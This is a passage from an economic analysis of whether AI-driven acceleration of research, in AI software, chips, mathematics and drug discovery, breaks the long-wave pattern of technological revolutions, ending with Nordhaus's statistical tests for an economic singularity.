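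Such reports may be too generous. METR (2026) gave reasons in July why the growing volume of code at Anthropic might overstate the gain. AI may write more than twice as much code for the same function, and some of its code serves minor purposes that nobody would have bothered with before, worth perhaps 5 to 20% as much as normal code. In the same note, METR guesses that AI would double the speed of research and development once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of four for doubling software progress. Most of the remaining gap comes from training compute, which she includes in the total, and from the rising difficulty of research.

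Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as progress divided by research labour. By that measure, getting twice the progress from ten times the labour means that productivity has fallen about fivefold. Part of the fall comes from a shortage of chips for experiments, and the rest comes from new ideas being harder to find. A long-wave theorist would see this decline as a sign that the technology is maturing.

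But Anthropic didn't have to hire ten times as many people, as corn breeders or chipmakers would have, because AI supplied most of the extra effort. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, equivalent to about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached about $23,000 a day. Continued acceleration therefore also depends on how cheaply chips can run these agents.

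### One doubling and two possible futures

A one-time doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with both a boom that fades and the start of lasting acceleration. Cotra points out that the difficulty of finding new ideas then rises faster than before, while the human staff grows at its old rate, so AI has to make researchers ever more productive just to hold the new pace. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would slow again.

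Assume that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, no work is duplicated, and software is now improving at twice its old speed. In the growth model from earlier, the speed measured later would then depend on the returns to research, r.

| Software efficiency compared with now | Speed if r = 0.7 | Speed if r = 1.07 | Speed if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
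| 4 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 times | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

METR's interval for Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A measurement that imprecise could hardly distinguish the three cases after one doubling of efficiency, but it should detect the fading boom after two. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency would have to rise about 170-fold before the speed exceeded 2.8.

In practice, people still do part of the research and the supply of chips is growing, which could sustain the pace even if r were well below 1. To be useful, a series of measurements would have to record staff and computing power as well as the models' abilities. METR saw such data for one period, but a single average over a year cannot show whether the pace was rising or falling by the year's end.

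### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubled in some field by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled. Tadepalli compares his result with those of Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
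|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models, with training efficiency as a check | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

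Most of the central estimates are above 1, and so is the whole range for language models, the field closest to today's AI. But four of the six ranges include values below 1. Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 after accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

A small change in the estimated speed of efficiency progress can change Tadepalli's answer. He prefers to measure how fast the computing power needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen, which alone would give an r of about 1.36. Because that measure rests on a few models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers r to 1.07. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 85% of the fifth of his simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

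He measures research effort by the staff of leading laboratories, which leaves out AI's work. If effort including AI grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, r would be almost exactly 1, and if it grew much faster, r would be clearly below 1. Estimates based on headcount will therefore increasingly overstate the returns as AI does more of the research.

All these estimates measure past returns, and future returns may be lower. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. New approaches may bring new easy gains, as reasoning models did, but no one can tell from past values of r how many such approaches remain.

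### Better chips and more chips

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three ways in which AI can improve AI: by improving its software, by designing better chips, and by building more chips with the help of robots. For each, it gives a rough probability that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance combined with the loops above it |
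|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, perhaps slightly more | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | clearly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts with an r of about 5. It lowers this to 3 because it assumes that thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles r to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and cuts it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Finally, it lowers r again because experts warn that current chip designs are near their physical limits. Each step is a judgement, but r could fall well below 4 and still exceed 1.

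The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so r is about 1 even without better robots. Any improvement in their design raises r, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

The loops with the best chance of accelerating are also the slowest, and no robot workforce can yet build a chip factory alone. A short boom driven by software could fade before the other loops took over, leaving a slowdown like the one between two technological revolutions. Forethought also leaves regulation and other human obstacles out of its probabilities. It expects r to fall below 1 eventually in any case, which would make any acceleration one part of an S-curve.

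People still build the chips, and the number they make limits how many experiments and AI researchers a company can run. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that total capacity to run AI agents had grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit them better, but it expects that growth to slow.

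Growth in chip sales slowed before AI progress sped up, so a worldwide surge in computing power does not obviously explain the speedup, although a single company could have bought chips faster than the rest. But 4.6 times the capacity can run 4.6 times as many copies of an AI researcher without better software. Part of the effort that METR credits to AI may therefore come from chip factories that people built, and that part would fade if the supply of chips slowed.

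Growth in chip sales will have to slow at some point, because ten more years of 2.5-fold growth a year would make sales nearly 10,000 times as large. Higher revenue can pay for some of that growth. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual pace in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total revenue growth sped up because Anthropic made up a larger share of the total, which can happen even if no company grows faster than before.

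### A steep stretch or a self-renewing technology

A long-wave theorist can treat all this as the steep part of an S-curve. In Perez's account, the period of fastest improvement begins once a technology has a dominant design, and AI's may be large language models that reason. AI agents would then bring a one-time gain, like the software that freed engineers from drawing circuits by hand, and progress would slow once agents did most of the tasks that suit them. The large increase in effort for a doubling of speed supports this view, as do the values of r below 1.

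The other possibility is that AI now renews its own potential. AI progress at Anthropic has sped up, and METR attributes most of the change to AI. Chip design software, by comparison, never sped up Moore's law. The change also surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If help from AI were already running into limits, forecasts would more likely have been too high.

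The evidence for a few more years of rapid progress is stronger than the evidence for either view of what comes afterwards. An r slightly below 1 would still allow enormous improvements before anyone noticed a slowdown, particularly while the number of chips keeps growing. About a year of faster progress is also little evidence about long-wave theory, which describes changes over decades.

People might also slow AI research deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies in September to "pace the frontier", and White's letter mentions his proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. If governments adopted one, AI progress could level off while the technology still had plenty of potential. To distinguish such a slowdown from the technology maturing, researchers would need to know how much progress each unit of research effort still produced, and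 Anthropic keeps much of that information confidential.

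## Mathematics and medicine after AI speeds up discovery

Faster research can extend a technological revolution only if its results reach the rest of the economy. Mathematics and medicine are near opposite extremes in how quickly results can be put to use. A computer can check a proof within a day, but a new drug needs years of tests on people before anyone may sell it. AI has sped up discovery in both fields, so comparing them gives an idea of how much of that speed is lost before a discovery is used.

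### Six months in mathematics

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes three mathematical results from 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. It was the first fairly famous problem that a language model had settled. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

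Test scores rose just as steeply. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems. When its hardest tier opened in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's mathematical library, and several independent programs checked the proof.

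Understanding the proof will take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading that many would take almost 14 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. So even in mathematics, AI can produce results faster than people can understand them.

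The economic effect will probably be small for some time, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books already explore its consequences. The new ideas in the proof may be more useful than its conclusion, but someone has to identify them first.

### Protein structures and protein designs

Biology has been slower to benefit, which Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributed to its dependence on laboratory work. The main exception is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does in the body depends largely on how the chain folds. Determining one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and in about fifty years biologists had worked out roughly 200,000. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more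 than 200 million.

Hill and Stein (2026), cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that basic research increased on proteins whose structure AlphaFold had newly revealed, compared with proteins whose structure was already known. Basic research comes at the very start of drug development, and medicine did not speed up anywhere near a thousandfold.

AI may also steer scientists towards subjects they already know well. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of natural science papers published since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. The narrowing is slight, but it is consistent with the shift to small improvements in Bazzichi and colleagues' model.

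AI can now design proteins in addition to predicting their shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on the models' designs bound to all five targets the company had chosen. Binding matters because many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the detailed results.

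| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Altered fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first task was the hardest because there was no working protein to start from. Specialised biology models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for this task and chose which designs to test. The general-purpose model's success rate was one in nine, or about 11%, compared with 19% for the specialised model RFdiffusion when it was first published, although the two rates come from separate experiments. It is remarkable that a general-purpose model came within a factor of two of a specialised one, and its success rate is high enough to be useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs. But a protein that binds in a test tube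 is still far from being a medicine.

### Drugs in human trials

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites estimates that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Most of that time goes into three phases of human trials. The figures below are from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

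| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | about 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplied together, these shares imply that 6 or 7% of drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. In *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, Beasley (2026) reports that regulators approve a higher share of candidates, around 12%, and that this share has changed little in decades.

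*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), the most careful count of AI's record, found 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials in 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 had succeeded, while four of ten had succeeded in phase 2. The phase 1 result is clearly better than usual, but the phase 2 result is not, since three or four of ten ordinary drugs would succeed at that stage.

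The difference between the phases makes sense because AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which is most of what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether the molecule acts on something that causes the disease, and even a perfectly designed drug fails if it doesn't. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 87.5% and changed nothing else, only 25% more drugs would reach patients, whereas doubling the phase 2 success rate would double the number.

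As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The psoriasis drug zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027. But there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered, and Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Other candidates have failed. For example, Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial.

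Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, is a clearer case because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. Lin (2026) reports in Yicai's *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率* that the first patient has joined its phase 3 trial. Insilico announced the molecule in early 2021, so more than five years passed between the end of discovery and the start of this final phase of testing.

| Step | Conventional | With AI |
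|---|---|---|
| From target to first active molecules | 1 year | 2 months |
| From active molecules to a promising lead | 1.5 years | 4 months |
| From the lead to a candidate for testing | 2 years | 11 months |

AI cuts these steps from four and a half years to 17 months. If the whole process would otherwise take 15 years, that saves about a fifth of the time. Even instant discovery would save only 30%, because the trials are what Jones calls the weak link.

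### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known forecast of how far AI could speed up medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period would begin once there is what he calls powerful AI, a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026.

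Amodei's estimate of a roughly tenfold speed-up already allows for slow trials and experiments. He argued that a small number of broad discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that people could often have made them sooner. For example, researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences behind CRISPR in 1987 but did not turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012, a gap that more talent might have closed.

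Two years later, the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum notes that Isomorphic, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, raised $5 billion in 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved into biotechnology. But he strongly doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, were also unimpressed by the results so far. This is at most weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because a drug that AI designed on the day he published his essay would normally still be in trials, and people disagree about whether powerful AI has arrived.

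Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on trials, according to Beasley. If a tenfold speed-up in medical progress meant ten times as many approved drugs, trials would cost roughly $1.4 trillion a year at today's success rate and cost per trial. If 60% of candidates succeeded instead of 12%, companies would need to test only twice as many, although each would cost more on average because more of them would go through every phase. Amodei's forecast therefore depends much more on choosing the right drugs than on inventing more of them. He might reply that the number of approvals is the wrong measure, because one cure for a common disease is worth dozens of ordinary drugs.

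Fifty years of progress in five to ten would be a whole long wave's worth in one field. But the forecast doesn't imply that biology would keep moving at this pace. If AI mostly brought forward discoveries that people would have made anyway, the easier ones could run out sooner, making the wave short and steep.

### Factory electrification and the speed of adoption

The strongest reply in defence of long-wave theory is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although the paper is not about long waves. It argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. Methods can improve every few months while a hospital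 or a bank takes years to rely on them, particularly where a mistake could hurt someone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, and owners often built factories with several floors to keep the shaft short. When electric motors arrived, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

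The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This layout required new buildings, new skills and much trial and error, and owners had little reason to abandon a multi-storey factory that still made money. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and more than three quarters in 1929. Factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882.

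If adoption takes up 40 years of a 50-year wave, AI that made invention instant would shorten the wave by only ten years. This estimate is crude, but it is consistent with Perez's observation that public institutions lag decades behind companies. Slow adoption also explains how the same technology can produce achievements in mathematics but no approved drugs.

AI companies' revenue suggests that AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, because much office work already takes place on computers and needs no new building. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can start using a tool long before they reorganise their work around it, the stage that delayed the gains from electricity. In a September 2025 guide to their argument that AI is a "normal" technology, they stressed that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable, and that AI's abilities can improve rapidly while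 its effects arrive slowly.

*Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) questioned whether more research output means more progress, since the number of scientific papers has multiplied while, by several measures, progress has not. AI could widen that gap if scientists produced results faster than anyone could understand them. The Riemann proof supports this worry somewhat, but it also shows that AI can do far more than produce minor papers.

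Slow adoption is a good argument against explosive growth, but it does not guarantee a downswing. Suppose each new technology takes 40 years to spread. If one arrives every 50 years, there are ten years in each cycle when nothing new is spreading. If one arrives every ten years, four are spreading at any time and the gap disappears. AI that kept producing important inventions could therefore smooth out the long waves even if each technology spread as slowly as before.

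A long-wave theorist could reply that the four technologies would compete for the same engineers, investors and customers, so each would spread more slowly. Perez would add that a society can reorganise itself around only one set of ideas at a time. Both arguments depend on how much change companies and governments can handle at once. Earlier revolutions offer little evidence about that, because none of them produced so many important inventions together.

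### Automating ordinary work

Faster economic growth might not depend on invention. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), partly in reply to Amodei and other heads of AI companies. Research is a small part of the economy. The United States spends about 3.5% of its output on research and development, while workers receive around 60% of national income. Erdil and Barnett cite official estimates that private research added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth after the late 1980s. A large share of growth in output per worker came from giving workers more and better equipment.

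Those figures probably understate research's contribution, because they leave out public research and much of the benefit that companies gain from one another's ideas. Better equipment is also partly a product of earlier research. But Erdil and Barnett also argue, without relying on the figures, that an AI that could replace scientists completely could replace most other workers too, because many of a scientist's tasks involve handling equipment, supervising people or coordinating a project. They therefore expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it transforms research as a whole.

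Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements suggest that AI research may be an exception to Erdil and Barnett's point, since AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. The point holds well in medicine. Drug companies spend most of their trial budgets on recruiting patients, running clinics and collecting data, and better hypotheses do not make that work cheaper.

Whether AI breaks the long-wave pattern depends on how far automation goes. If AI takes over most office work but goes no further, the resulting boom fades, which fits the pattern. If machines also do most other work, output can keep growing quickly with little new invention, as in Trammell and Korinek's growth model. That would break the pattern even if AI did not renew a technology's potential.

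### Shorter trials and faster adoption

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows that trials can be much faster when governments and companies want them to be. Moderna settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. The company relied on decades of earlier research, but it did not need modern AI. It saved time because governments paid in advance, trial phases overlapped, and infections were so common that a trial of 30,000 people produced a result within months.

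Better drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so researchers need a great many patients to detect the benefit. A common rule of thumb puts numbers on this:

patients per group ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (their standard deviation). A trial of a weak drug, with d = 0.2, needs about 400 patients in each of the treated and comparison groups. A trial of a drug twice as effective, with d = 0.4, needs about 100 in each. If AI found drugs that worked much better, researchers could recruit enough patients in a fraction of the time.

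Safety testing sets a separate minimum on the size and length of drug trials. If n people take a drug and none of them has a certain side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n. After a trial of 100 people with no deaths, a fatal reaction could still affect about 3% of patients. Ruling out a side effect more common than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people, no matter how well the drug works. Some effects also take years to appear, and more computing power doesn't make them appear sooner.

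Simulation might make some trials unnecessary. Beasley describes BioinvestGPT, a Danish company that predicted in July that a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis would bring no significant benefit. The drug failed its late-stage trial, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value. The company got five of six such predictions right, which is promising, but the sample is small. If those trials failed at the usual phase 3 rate, someone who always predicted failure would have about a 50% chance of doing at least as well.

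The biophysicist Michael Levitt told a conference in Shanghai that trials are hard to simulate because scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but no good model of a patient, and the patients in a trial are all different. More data could help, but Lin reports that drug companies seldom share the results of their failures, which a model would need to recognise future failures. Most of the companies' AI spending has also gone to designing molecules. Beasley cites the consultancy McKinsey, which put investment in AI drug discovery at $8.4 billion in 2025 and found that little of it went to the main bottlenecks, such as proving that a drug works.

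In autumn 2026, US regulators announced measures to speed up clinical trials, and a federal official said these could open a way for predictive AI. Institutions generally adapted later than this in earlier technological revolutions. But so far the regulators have only changed procedures and have not accepted simulated patients in place of real ones.

Drugs can also take years to spread after approval. The FDA approved the first GLP-1 drug, a diabetes treatment in the same family as Ozempic, in 2005. By 2024, about one in eight American adults had taken a GLP-1 drug, according to a survey by the health research organisation KFF. Part of that delay was the time it took to develop better versions and find new uses. Manufacturers also struggled to make enough, and many insurers refused to cover the drugs for weight loss.

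If this family is a guide, a new kind of drug might take 4.5 years to discover, 10.5 to test and approve, and 19 to reach wide use, for a total of 34 years. Instant discovery would shorten the total to 29.5 years. Halving the other two stages would shorten it to about 19, even if discovery took as long as before. Most of that gain would come from factories, insurers and doctors moving faster, and AI could help with much of their work long before it could simulate a patient.

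## Tests for accelerating growth in economic statistics

Discoveries can take decades to reach their users, so faster research might not appear in economic statistics for a long time. Some economists nevertheless expect the statistics to show early signs if growth is about to take off. The best-known search for such signs is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the American economist William Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021). He defines a singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20% a year, and asks whether American data up to about 2013 show any movement towards it.

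### Two routes to faster growth

Rapid progress in computing need not speed up the economy, because people also need food, houses and energy. For Nordhaus, the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and other things. If σ is below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, information takes a shrinking share of spending as it improves. If σ is above 1, buyers switch to information so heavily as it improves that they spend more on it in total, and its progress contributes more and more to overall growth.

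The first of Nordhaus's two routes runs through consumers. If productivity grows at a rate h₁ in information industries and h₂ elsewhere, spending on information relative to other things grows each year by:

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

If σ is 1.25 and information grows 10% a year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow, information's share rises by 2.5% a year. Computers accounted for about 2% of American consumer spending in 2000, so their share would reach about 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. But this shift added only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Nordhaus calls the effect "Baumol's cost euphoria" because it is the reverse of the cost disease.

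In the second route, companies can replace workers with computers and software. This route is more powerful because the economy can use its extra output to make more of these. In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and σ is again 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades, then rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

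Robin Hanson pointed out in his Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even with a constant rate of innovation. The model therefore leaves out automated research, which would raise the 10% rate itself. Most of Nordhaus's tests check whether the economy is shifting toward things that already improve quickly, so a negative result is weaker evidence about AI that speeds up invention.

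### Nordhaus's results

The first test in the table concerns consumers and the other six concern production.

| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods whose relative price falls | Rising share | Slightly falling share, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Rising | 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
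| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falling ever faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Capital per unit of output, adjusted for quality | Rising rapidly | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
| Information's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
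| Growth of real hourly pay | Rising | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

Even the two positive results imply that a singularity is far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 and found that the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

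These two results also fit the long-wave pattern. As a technological revolution spreads, its equipment's share of the capital stock rises along an S-curve and eventually levels off. A share that has risen from 3% to 6% could level off at 10% or continue to 100%. Computers and other information-processing equipment, one part of the information sector, even fell from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

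The consumer test is less conclusive than its overall result suggests. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in up to 90 categories of goods and services. Over the whole period, people tended to spend a smaller share on whatever became relatively cheaper, which implies a σ below 1. Between 1990 and 2013 they tended to spend a larger share on it, although the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. If that reversal was real, consumer spending may have begun to meet the test for accelerating growth as the internet spread.

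Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces because many of its services are free. Nordhaus replied with a rough estimate that the time people spent online for personal purposes was worth 0.7% of GDP in 2015. Leaving it out would have lowered measured growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year over two decades. Free AI services pose the same problem, but to hide a one-point acceleration in growth, their unmeasured value would have to rise by 1% of GDP every year. On Nordhaus's estimate, that is more than the internet's total over 20 years.

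### American figures for 2025 and 2026

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the most up-to-date official indicator. The figures below cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of American GDP. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and the others from its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in August.

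| Period | Growth of labour productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years after the financial crisis, but only to its long-run average. This 0.6-point recovery is also well within the range of Korotayev and Tsirel's long wave, in which world growth rises by about one point from trough to peak. AI can explain at most part of the improvement, since the period measured begins three years before ChatGPT's release.

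A single quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide to whether growth is accelerating. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate well above the previous quarter's 1.4% but below the 5.2% of a year earlier. The rate fell to 1.6% in the following quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated that quarter's rate at 2.8%, and the revision of 1.2 percentage points was twice the long wave's effect on growth in an average upswing year.

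Total factor productivity would be a better sign of faster innovation, because labour productivity also rises when companies buy more equipment. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it grew by 1.2% a year in private business from 1950 to 2023. Nordhaus found 1.3% for the years to 2014, which suggests little or no acceleration after that. In 2025, companies added equipment while hours worked rose by only 0.4%, so total factor productivity almost certainly grew by less than the 2.1% rise in labour productivity.

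Investment has changed more. The Irish Times put four companies' spending on data centres in 2025 and 2026 at $750 billion. That averages more than 1% of American GDP a year, although the companies spend some of it abroad. If such spending continues, information's share of capital should rise. An investment boom without a matching rise in productivity could be the start of an acceleration, but Perez also expects one during installation.

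Capital's share of income is the only indicator that now looks unusual. Workers received 52.9% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving a non-labour share of 47.1%. At the pace Nordhaus found after 2000, the non-labour share would not reach 80% until about 2100. But the same data imply that it rose by nearly two points in the latest year, about four times that pace. If it kept rising that fast, it would pass 80% in less than 20 years.

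Rising prices explain the jump more simply than AI does. Over that year, businesses raised their prices by 4.7%, while their labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.4%. The difference went to profits and other non-labour income. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share rises because capital does more of the production, which should make productivity accelerate. Productivity growth did not pick up. The figures also fail his wage test, since hourly pay fell by about 1% relative to the prices businesses charged, when it should have been rising ever faster.

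### Whether acceleration would give early warning

In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of siguilarity in economics*, the economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue that explosive growth will come late, if at all. Some forecasters expect AI to raise growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. He argues that if such a change were near, important macroeconomic indicators would already be behaving strangely, which they are not. He also relies on Baumol's cost disease.

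The figures for 2026 mostly support his description of the economy, but his conclusion also requires the signs to appear long before the take-off. They would in Nordhaus's model, where capital's share of income rises slowly for decades, but might not if a small industry grew extremely fast.

Suppose AI services make up 0.1% of an economy and double every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth would be:

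| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 4.8% |
| 7 | 7.3% |

The acceleration is smaller than ordinary fluctuations in growth for the first four years, but unmistakable three years later. The example assumes that AI services keep their value as they become plentiful. If their price fell as fast as their quantity rose, the industry would remain a tiny part of the economy, as Kapeliushnikov expects.

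The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* asked whether Nordhaus's tests are a good check on forecasts of AI itself. They are a poor check because adoption is slow, so AI research could accelerate for years before output does. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, in a year when national productivity grew at its usual rate. *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, published in early 2026 by the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, still described AI adoption as limited, though rising.

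This reply removes an objection to explosive growth but provides no evidence that such growth will happen. It also brings the forecast closer to long-wave theory. If companies need decades to adopt what AI invents, growth builds up gradually, as in an ordinary upswing. Anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why the delay in adoption that hides it today will not also slow it later.

### How long a record is needed

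Even with perfect information about research, accelerating progress is hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth at first. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how hard this is. It starts from the growth model in which AI does all the research, with returns to research (r) of about 1.4, but has progress come in separate ideas that arrive at random rather than in a smooth flow. Each idea multiplies the ability of AI software by the same factor.

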